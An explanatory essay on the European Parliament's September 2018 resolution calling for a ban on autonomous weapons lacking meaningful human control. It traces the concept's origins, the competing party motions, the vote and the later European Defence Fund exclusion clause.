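# The European Parliament's 2018 call to ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

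## Autonomous weapons and the idea of meaningful human control before 2018

On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It defined these as weapons that select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The non-binding resolution asked the EU to agree on a single policy and to work for an international treaty banning such weapons. A small British campaign group had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" five years earlier, in an argument over how much of the decision to kill a person an army may hand to a machine.

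### Autonomy and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends only on these two tasks, which diplomats call the critical functions. Selecting a target includes finding, identifying, tracking and choosing it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands without help is not an autonomous weapon if a crew on the ground picks the target and fires.

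Automatic machines are harder to distinguish from autonomous ones. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, separated the two by their surroundings. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, runs in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one operates in an open and changing setting, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. This distinction is hard to apply on a battlefield. Heyns wrote that no army had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but his report lists the American Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy, a fire-and-forget weapon that seeks out and destroys radar emitters. Read literally, his definition of an autonomous machine fits both weapons. Whether a ban would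 cover them depends on its wording, and the Parliament's party groups proposed competing definitions in 2018.

Another common way to classify weapons is by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation that put these terms into wide use, calls a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human is out of the loop, or is on the loop but supervises too little to make a difference. The US Department of Defense uses "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, for both supervised and unsupervised weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Heyns explained that a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information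 its supervisor has no practical way of seeing, which leaves the supervisor little real power to override it.

### How the issue reached the UN

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. The Pentagon issued its own rules, Directive 3000.09, the same week. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Heyns's report came out.

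Heyns urged each state to declare a moratorium on aspects of these weapons while a high-level panel worked out a common policy, but he did not ask for a ban. The most original part of his report concerns who should answer for a wrongful death, since a robot cannot. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but a commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that test to apply. Many people build such a machine, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. If it were left to victims to sue the manufacturer, they would have to do so in a foreign country, often without money. Heyns argued that if nobody can suitably be held responsible, the weapon itself should count as unlawful. He also suggested solutions, such as naming the responsible person in advance or recording every lethal operation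 and reviewing the footage.

States first debated autonomous weapons on 30 May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The debate then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as those on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war. The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol by objecting, or insist on weaker wording before it agrees not to object. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. The experts met again in 2015 and 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts has continued the talks in Geneva since 2017.

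### What the principle asks for

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper about British policy that compared two official statements. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, however, described the move from a drone that reports a target to one that fires on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and the result as potentially "entirely legal". The two statements are compatible if "human control" is defined loosely enough, since, as Article 36 observed, somebody sets some parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful".

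Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack and named three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked governments what would count as such control.

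In a background paper for the CCW's experts, Article 36 (2016) explained more fully what the principle requires in practice. It said a weapon has to behave predictably, fail safely and be simple enough for its users to understand. It also said the people planning an attack need to know what they are trying to achieve and avoid, how far the blast will reach and whether civilians are nearby. They also need to know what kinds of object the sensors will identify as targets, including objects that nobody means to hit.

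The area and duration of a weapon's operation matter because its predictability depends on its surroundings as much as on the machine. People and vehicles move in and out of the area, and the commander's aims may change after launch. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or longer operation always means less control, although a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. Within those limits, a person has to judge the situation and activate the weapon while the information is still current. If the weapon is to run for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it. Finally, people must be accountable for the result, and Article 36 includes those who produced the technology and the intelligence as well as the commander.

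A radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy, for example, could plausibly meet all of these requirements if it were sent over a strip of coast for ten minutes to attack radars that the commander had located that morning. If it circled over a whole province for hours, it might strike a radar beside a hospital that the commander had never heard of, and no person would have judged that attack.

The legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must check that the objective is military, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call the attack off if the facts change. Because a machine runs a process rather than applying these rules, a human has to anticipate its results. If an army described a week of roaming strikes as one "attack", a single judgement at the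 outset would cover all of them. Article 36 feared that autonomy would gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way, until human judgement over each one protected hardly anyone.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how soldiers control the weapons they already have. A pilot who fires a missile beyond visual range sees only what sensors and computers show. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles without a separate human command for each one. They argued that a definition outlawing such weapons has little chance of adoption and misses what is new about autonomy. They particularly criticized the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that had demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of aborting every attack. Soldiers have lacked perfect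 awareness of distant targets since the catapult, and they could not abort an attack once the stone was in the air.

Their own version has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

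They wanted to exclude the case of a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, but has no control over its use.

This analysis and Article 36's differ less on aborting attacks than they seem to, since Article 36 raised the need to intervene mainly for systems that run for a long time, and a missile flies for seconds or minutes. Horowitz and Scharre described, without taking a side, the deeper question of whether the principle merely helps armies follow existing law or adds a new rule to it. If it adds a rule, a weapon could comply with every existing law of war and still be illegal.

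Seven months before the Parliament's vote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* draws on theories of free will and moral responsibility to propose two necessary conditions. One, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If there were children at the target, the system would detect them and change its behaviour accordingly. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A targeting system could have the same flaw despite an excellent test record.

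The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice, as it does with a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but chose to drink beforehand. Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon directly, so a weapon might meet both with its commander far away. Having an operator approve every shot might not be enough to meet either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of their day would fail the tracking condition if left to start attacks in an unstructured environment. They also conceded that a system can serve bad ends even under perfectly meaningful control.

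### Three objections

The oldest complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is vague. Horowitz and Scharre, who were sympathetic to the idea, warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that people were already using it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments defined them, and that the phrase was meant to start that process.

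This is a better defence of an opening bid in a negotiation than of a ban, because a government has to know which weapons a ban would make it give up. Later work has not settled which weapons those are. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, found that states agreed humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but that even supporters of the principle agreed on nothing beyond that. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, proposes judging each system by time, geography and discernment, which would at least give a weapons reviewer something to check.

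A more serious objection is that a ban might forbid weapons that kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Wittes (2012) made this objection mockingly in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, published within two weeks of *Losing Humanity*. Heyns treated the argument fairly, noting that robots do not act out of panic or revenge and do not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown figure, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. If such machines complied better with the law, there might even be a duty to use them.

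Heyns replied with a practical argument and a moral one. In practice, a machine would struggle to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or to tell a fighter out of uniform from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. The difficulty would vary with the setting, and Heyns conceded that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might be acceptable on practical grounds. The weapons could also reduce deaths in each conflict but cause more overall, if governments found it easier to start wars. The moral argument does not depend on technology. Heyns held that even if the machines saved lives on average, a person should make the decision to kill and bear its weight, including when the target is an enemy soldier. This argument will not persuade readers who think the number of deaths settles the matter, and those who accept it will still object to the weapons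 however good the sensors become.

The third objection comes from the United States, which has its own formula. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from 2012 and remains in the January 2023 reissue, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It is deliberately flexible, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a U.S. government paper of August 2018, according to which no fixed level of judgement suits every case. The formula also comes with engineering requirements that the campaigners' phrase lacks, including realistic testing, time limits on operation and protection against tampering. Heyns had praised the 2012 directive as a kind of moratorium, while Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the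 new version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Its practical weakness is that the same department decides what is appropriate and can change its rules.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking what would happen to its safeguards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill does not specify what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy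 Is Up For Debate*. The American formula is therefore undefined in much the same way as "meaningful human control", the formula it competes with.

### Do people overrule the machine?

Both formulas depend on a human reviewer being able to disagree with a computer's choice of target. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to go along with the computer, and two experiments from 2024 measured it in military-style tasks.

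In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers operate a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as hostile or not. They then saw one image again without its symbol, made a judgement, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance.

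Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable, so training may help. Neither experiment tested serving officers with real lives at stake, so the results do not apply directly to a military headquarters.

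There is less evidence from operations. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq War and killed the pilots. These incidents show that trained crews do not always catch a machine's error, but two cases are too few to establish how often they do.

The best-known recent example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had checked a sample and found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described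 Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Even if the officers' account is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it fired nothing and a person approved each target. A rule that required only a human in the loop would have allowed it. Article 36's first requirement, that the operator know why the machine proposed each target, is much harder to meet in 20 seconds.

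## How the resolution of September 2018 was drafted, argued and adopted

The European Parliament helps to write EU laws and budgets, but on foreign policy its members can mostly only advise. In resolutions like the one of September 2018, they state a position and press other institutions to adopt it. They cannot make a government sign a treaty or give up a weapon, and a common EU position needs the agreement of the member states. Two days after the vote, officials drew up a list of the Parliament's latest acts, with the resolution on autonomous weapons as the twelfth item, and invited the Council, where the member states' governments meet, to take note of it.

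The Parliament had asked for a ban before. In February 2014 its members voted by 534 to 49 for a resolution on armed drones that also called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). On 5 July 2018 they approved another text on the subject by 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, according to the campaign's *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. These totals are a poor measure of support for a ban, because members voted on whole texts and the 2014 one was mainly about drones.

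The wording also changed. In 2014 the members wanted to ban weapons that allow strikes "without human intervention". That would have allowed weapons operated by Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser, who intervenes without controlling anything. By September 2018 the members were describing their earlier calls as aimed at strikes without "meaningful human control", as quoted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018).

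### The competing motions

The Greens/EFA group said after the vote that it had started both the debate and the resolution (Greens/EFA, 2018). Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, shows that the debate was first due on 3 July and later moved to 11 September. Under the short procedure used, the High Representative makes a statement, members debate it, and the Parliament closes the debate with a resolution, without a committee spending months on a report. According to the European Parliament's *Agenda* (2018), motions were due at 1 p.m. on 5 September, and there were seven. The groups then had until 7 p.m. on 10 September to agree on a joint motion, and one more hour to propose amendments to it.

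The Greens and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) filed motions that agreed on the need for a common EU position but on little else. The Greens' motion, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), asked the EU to work for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. It also called for an end to research on such weapons, their development and their production. The Greens were mainly worried about an arms race and the speed of war, and they repeated a warning from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies that people would be unable to follow conflicts fought at machine speed. They wanted the EU to settle its position before the parties to the CCW met in November 2018.

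In the EPP's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) wanted the EU to agree on working definitions first and did not ask for a ban. They proposed two definitions. A weapon would count as autonomous if its makers had specifically designed it to change its own built-in logic, "disregard its original tasking" and change its rules of engagement, all without a human. Human control would count as meaningful if the operator could give the weapon a new task or break off an attack to comply with the law of war. The EPP members also warned that Europe might lose its "technological edge" if it restricted itself too much while other powers did not.

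The EPP's definition of autonomy is very narrow. A weapon has to meet all of its conditions, because they are joined by "and", and it is hard to see why an army would want a weapon designed to disregard its orders. A machine that searched for targets for hours by fixed rules would not count as autonomous, however little anyone knew about what it would hit.

The EPP's test of control is more useful because an inspector could check whether a weapon has a working abort command. However, it does not require the operator to know anything about the target. A draft that governments were negotiating in Geneva in 2026 contains similar conditions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft requires that only a human can change the weapon's targets and that someone can deactivate it. It also limits the time, area and number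 of attacks, which the EPP did not propose. The resemblance does not show that the negotiators borrowed from the EPP.

### What went into the adopted text

The adopted resolution, P8_TA(2018)0341, begins with a list of documents, most of which appear to come from the Greens' motion. That motion cited Heyns's UN report and the 2015 and 2017 open letters signed by AI researchers and company founders, while the EPP's motion cited none of these. The resolution draws on Heyns's work, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018). It also cites both letters, in a passage that Conn quotes in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018). The negotiators added a pledge by 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use autonomous weapons.

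The next part is the recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give a resolution's reasons. They define lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons that lack meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". This wording is close to the Greens' and replaces the EPP's idea of a machine that rewrites its own logic. According to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the members noted that an unknown number of countries and companies were reportedly developing such weapons. They gave examples that neither the Greens nor the EPP had used, from missiles "capable of selective targeting" to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight.

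The recital on the arms race came from the Greens' motion, which said that the weapons could fundamentally change warfare, greatly speed up hostile encounters and set off an unprecedented arms race. The adopted version, as quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, omits the point about speed and refers to "an unprecedented and uncontrolled arms race". The recital on the founders' letter, as Conn quotes it, likewise keeps their plea to prevent an arms race but omits their warning about conflicts too fast for people to follow. The EPP supplied the statement that human involvement and oversight are central to lethal decisions, because humans remain accountable for them. A recital on bad code and cyber-attacks came from neither motion.

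The Greens got most of what they wanted in the operative paragraphs. Parliament asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to adopt, before the November meeting, a common position that would ensure meaningful human control "including during deployment". It also asked them to work towards negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" prohibiting LAWS. The second request was more specific than the Greens' call to work for a ban, since it specified the kind of agreement and the next step towards it.

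The Greens appear to have conceded on research. The European Parliament's summary mentions preventing production, and its press release mentions development and production, but neither mentions research. Greens/EFA said the joint text stressed that the future European Defence Fund should not finance killer robots. The commitment in the official summary is milder. Members recalled their March 2018 position on defence industry funding and said they were willing to take a similar one on the Fund.

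The official summary omits the EPP's warning about a lost technological edge, its test of meaningful control and its demand for operator training. It is less clear whether the negotiators dropped the EPP's exemption for missile defence. In one paragraph, Gahler and colleagues had written that no weapon in use by EU forces or their allies was a LAWS, that weapons designed to defend against missiles, munitions and aircraft were not LAWS either, and that a human should take any decision to fire on an aircraft with people aboard. The summary repeats the statement about EU forces, without the allies, but does not mention the exemption. Because summaries leave things out and the negotiators kept part of the paragraph, they may well have kept the exemption too.

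### Three weapons under two definitions

Defining LAWS by the absence of meaningful human control makes the scope of the ban depend on the word "meaningful". It also makes some of the text redundant. The members called for preventing the production of any LAWS "lacking human control in critical functions", but by their own definition every LAWS lacks it. The EPP's definitions are at least clear when applied, as three examples show.

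The first is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself. The gun is a LAWS under the adopted definition if meaningful control means approving each target, but not if it is enough for a captain who understands the gun to switch it on for a known threat and be able to switch it off.

The EPP's text permits the gun because it follows fixed rules, the crew can stop it, and it matches the description in the exemption. The EPP also put "automated" systems outside the category, and Watts points out in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British military doctrine used that word for Phalanx. The EPP would require only a human decision before the gun fired on a crewed aircraft.

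The Parliament had in effect taken the permissive view of guns such as Phalanx. The Royal Navy used Phalanx, and the United Kingdom was still an EU member in 2018. If "EU forces" includes the forces of member states, the statement that they operated no LAWS is true only if the gun was under meaningful control or exempt. Norway reached a similar result without a list of exemptions. A 2017 Norwegian statement, reproduced in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, excluded highly automatic weapons that work within tight limits of space and time.

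A loitering munition, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, circles until it finds a target. A commander chooses the area and the type of target, and the munition then selects the individual radar. Because the adopted definition refers to "individual targets", a strict reader would always call the munition a LAWS. Someone who accepts control through limits on place and time might allow a short flight over a known coast but forbid a long one over a province. The EPP's definition allows both flights, because the munition never changes its own logic. If nobody can recall it after launch, it would fail the EPP's test of control but still not count as an autonomous weapon under the EPP's definition.

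The hardest case is a drone that loses its radio link to jamming after an operator has selected a tank and ordered an attack, then uses its camera to follow that tank for the last few seconds. A human has selected the individual target, much as with an ordinary guided missile, so the drone probably falls outside the adopted definition. The phrase "including during deployment" weakens this reading somewhat, because the operator can no longer stop the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the tank. If the drone lost the tank and searched for another, it would be a LAWS on almost any reading, because no human would have selected the new target.

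Under the EPP's definition, the drone on its original course is not autonomous, because it is carrying out its task rather than disregarding it. It still fails the EPP's test of control, because the operator can neither redirect nor stop it. The EPP's definition of autonomy therefore covers none of the three weapons as described, while the adopted definition could cover anywhere from none to all three.

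### The case for a ban

The recitals give reasons without connecting them. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Machines cannot make the legal judgements that an attack requires.
2. People must remain accountable for decisions about life and death.
3. Bad code or a cyber-attack could make the weapons malfunction.
4. The weapons threaten to start an arms race.
5. States should therefore ban them early.

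On judgement, the members said that machines "cannot make human-like decisions". The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that weighing civilian harm against military gain is hard even for the most experienced commanders. This difficulty is a reason for caution about machines, but it also lowers the human standard they have to match. The members' argument is strongest for attacks in a crowded city and weakest for a missile over open sea, where there is little to weigh. It also assumes that the machine has to make the judgement, but a commander can make it beforehand, provided the situation does not change before the weapon strikes.

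The Parliament's press release mixes the claim about judgement with the one about accountability by saying that machines cannot make such decisions "because" humans remain accountable. This does not follow, as a machine might decide well and still be unable to answer for the result. Accountability is better treated as a separate reason. Heyns's reasoning about commanders suggests that it counts most against weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee. When operators understand a weapon well, the argument supports clear rules on who answers for it more than it supports a ban.

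Software failure is a real danger, but other weapons share it. An enemy can also jam or take over the radio link of a remote-controlled drone, a risk that a drone without a link avoids. Autonomy increases the scale of failure, because the same mistake in a thousand copies of a program could cause a thousand wrong attacks before anyone noticed. Testing and limits on the number of weapons would reduce this risk but not remove it.

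The arms-race argument does not depend on how well any single weapon works. The Arms Control Association warns that nobody could test in advance how two adversaries' autonomous systems would react to each other at high speed, and that a crisis could turn into a war as a result. The Greens had written something similar about speed, but the adopted recital on the arms race left it out. The EPP saw the same competition and concluded that Europe should not restrict itself. That is a good objection to a ban by the EU alone, but a weaker one to the treaty that the members asked for, which would also bind Europe's rivals if they joined. However, Conn lists the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel as the strongest opponents of a ban at the UN talks that August. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries most able to compete in an arms race.

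Acting early makes sense because governments give up weapons more easily before they have bought them and built their plans around them. But an early ban has to describe weapons that do not exist yet. The EPP said that fully autonomous weapons had not arrived, while *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* counts some weapons already in service as autonomous by definition and considers them effective. The members included missiles that can select targets, which brought their description of LAWS close to weapons that armies already had. Together, the reasons make a good case for early limits on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that hunt people. They do not justify banning every machine that picks its own target, and the adopted definition does not specify where the limits should stop.

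### The debate and the vote

Federica Mogherini, the High Representative, addressed the Parliament on 11 September. The EU's diplomatic service summarised her position in four points in the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

- International law applies to all weapons.
- Humans must take the decisions to use lethal force, control the weapons and remain accountable.
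- The CCW is the right place to discuss and regulate them.
- Policy should not hold back civilian research, including research on AI.

The EEAS added that the resolution reflected this position, which is only partly true. Mogherini and the members agreed about human control, but none of the four points called for a treaty or a ban. The diplomats did write that regulation should define the "prohibited aspects" of the technology, which left room for some kind of ban. Mogherini also planned to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting a panel of technology experts she had first convened in June.

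Psaledakis (2018) reported for Reuters that most speakers in the debate supported the resolution. Bodil Valero, the Greens' spokesperson on security, said in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* that arms manufacturers would always look for profit in future weapons, but that these were "a step too far". Some members feared that legislation would limit research on AI for everyday use. Others raised the danger to Europe if it banned the weapons and other countries did not. Members with these concerns did not necessarily vote against the resolution. The EPP had included the second concern in its own motion and still co-sponsored the joint text.

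Members voted on the resolution at about a quarter past one on 12 September, in the same session as votes on copyright reform and the rule of law in Hungary. (The University of Pretoria gives the date as 11 September, the day of the debate.) The resolution passed with 566 votes in favour, 47 against and 73 abstentions, so about 82% of those voting supported it.

The English summary and Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* list six groups that tabled the joint text: the EPP, the Social Democrats, the liberals, the Greens, the Left and the Eurosceptic EFDD. The French version of the summary, the European Parliament's *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018), adds the Conservatives. The overall vote count does not give the political groups of the 120 members who voted against or abstained.

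The undefined word probably helped produce such a large majority, because a Green member could vote for the text as a ban on machines that choose whom to kill while an EPP member could believe it still allowed any weapon with a working abort command.

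## Defence funding rules and later votes in the Parliament, 2018 to 2026

Unlike a foreign policy resolution, a law that sets up an EU spending programme normally needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, so members can refuse to fund a weapon even though they cannot ban it. They first tried this with autonomous weapons in early 2018, about six months before the September resolution.

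### Where the exclusion came from

The European Commission had proposed spending €500 million in 2019 and 2020 to help companies from different countries develop defence equipment together. The Parliament's industry committee approved its version of the law in February 2018. The Greens voted against it, but Greens/EFA's *EU plans financial injection for bloated arms industry* says the majority backed the group's "initiative" to exclude weapons of mass destruction, landmines, cluster munitions and future autonomous weapons. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *MEPs approve first EU programme dedicated to the defence industry* describes the last category as fully autonomous weapons that can strike without meaningful human control.

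The committee did not object to armed drones as such. It noted in its report (European Parliament, 2018) that member states use unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels to strike military targets, and that the programme might help develop more of them. The Greens had also wanted a legal framework for the use of armed drones, but the majority rejected it.

On 13 March 2018 the full Parliament voted by 471 to 195, with 24 abstentions, to open negotiations with the governments based on the committee's text, according to Agence Europe's *Go-ahead for Françoise Grossetête for negotiations on programme to support defence industry* (2018). The Greens again voted against, although they claimed credit for the exclusion in the text.

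The exclusion did not pass automatically to the much larger European Defence Fund, which runs from 2021 to 2027. In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for Article 36, Turek (2024) traced how it was added. Turek is a lawyer at the Parliament but was writing in a personal capacity. The Commission's proposal mentioned the subject only in a recital, under which funding for weapons designed to strike without any human control should depend on developments in international law. The Parliament added a binding exclusion, which in its first version applied to lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting ...".

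That wording is almost the same as the definition in the September resolution. But the resolution referred back to the March position, so the exclusion owes more to March, when members first decided to ask for one. The September text probably supplied the wording of the first draft, most of which was dropped in negotiations with the governments. Without the September vote, members would probably still have asked for an exclusion, perhaps in different words.

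### What the clause excludes

The clause is in Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up the Fund. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, according to Turek. The article rules out funding for anything that international law prohibits. It also rules out funding to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection ...". This second rule applies only "when carrying out strikes against humans", and the Fund can still pay for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

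Turek infers from the separate rule that the lawmakers thought existing international law did not go far enough. This is plausible, since the separate rule would add nothing if the first already covered these weapons. But governments may have accepted the separate rule to secure the Parliament's agreement, without holding any view on international law.

The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "autonomous", "lethal" or "meaningful human control". "Lethal" presumably excludes weapons meant to disable people or jam equipment, but it is unclear whether it covers a weapon designed to destroy vehicles when there are people inside.

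The words "possibility for" change the test the most, because the Parliament's first draft required meaningful human control, while the final text requires only that such control be possible. A drone that can either wait for an operator to approve each target or pick its own targets offers that possibility, even if the army always lets it pick. There is a good reason for the change. The Fund pays for development, and the Commission can examine only a weapon's design, since it cannot know how an army will use the weapon ten years later. However, a manufacturer could probably make an excluded weapon eligible by adding a switch that turns on operator approval.

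The phrase "selection and engagement decisions" covers the same two tasks as the critical functions but drops the reference to "individual targets". A commander who tells a weapon to attack any artillery piece in a valley has arguably made a selection decision, though not about any particular gun. The word "and" is also ambiguous. If an operator can call off an attack but has no say in the choice of target, a strict reader would exclude the weapon because control over selection is missing, while a lenient reader would exclude it only if control over engagement were missing too.

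The phrase "strikes against humans" had no counterpart in the September resolution. Turek points out that it brings the clause closer to a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross and several governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Turek also warns that concerns about targeting people extend beyond weapons that nobody can control. The phrase could mean strikes aimed at people or any strike that is certain to kill people. The first reading is more natural, but it would allow the Fund to support an autonomous weapon that targets crewed vehicles.

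The exception for countermeasures resembles the EPP's proposed exemption for missile defence but is looser, because it does not list the threats a countermeasure may defend against. An army defending its own country could describe nearly any weapon as a defensive countermeasure.

The clause does not clearly exclude any of the three weapons discussed earlier:

- **The Phalanx ship's gun** is eligible on every ground. It fires at missiles, its crew can switch it off, and it is a defensive countermeasure. The last two grounds still hold if it fires at a crewed aircraft.
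- **The radar-hunting Harpy** is eligible if "against humans" means aimed at humans, even though the strike may kill the radar's operators. On the wider reading, it depends on whether choosing the area and type of target beforehand is enough control over selection.
- **The drone that follows a tank after losing its radio link** is probably eligible, because a person selected the tank and could have stopped the attack until the link failed. If its makers designed it to look for another tank on its own, it would be eligible only on the narrow reading of "against humans".

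The clause does exclude a machine built to find and kill people with no means for anyone to approve or stop the attack. Campaigners fear this weapon most, but it is a small part of what the September resolution could cover.

The clause also applies only to the Fund's own money, so member states remain free to develop the same weapon with national budgets. The Fund has €9.45 billion for seven years. That is about €1.35 billion a year, or about 1% of the nearly €130 billion that member states expected to invest in defence in 2025. The clause also does not clearly cover the underlying technology. A consortium could use the Fund's support to develop software that recognises people in camera images, which is not itself a weapon, and others could then build it into one.

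Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The resolution was not legally binding. Under a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), eligibility should also follow developments in international law. If a treaty banned a wider class of autonomous weapons and bound the EU's members, the article's first rule could stop the Fund from paying for them without an amendment to the regulation.

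### How the Commission checks

Companies apply to the Fund in groups, and each group has to assess the ethics of its own project. Before signing a funding agreement, the Commission screens every proposal with the help of independent experts, some of whom must know defence ethics. Projects that raise serious issues get a fuller assessment. The Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable, and it can attach conditions to the others.

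According to Turek, the application form covers subjects from embryonic stem cells to artificial intelligence. Applicants for a weapons project have to list the functions that will be automated or autonomous and say whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, they must explain how people "will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. These questions are sensible, but applicants have a financial interest in how they answer them. Turek recommended that officials from the Fund explain to governments in the international talks how they apply the test of meaningful human control.

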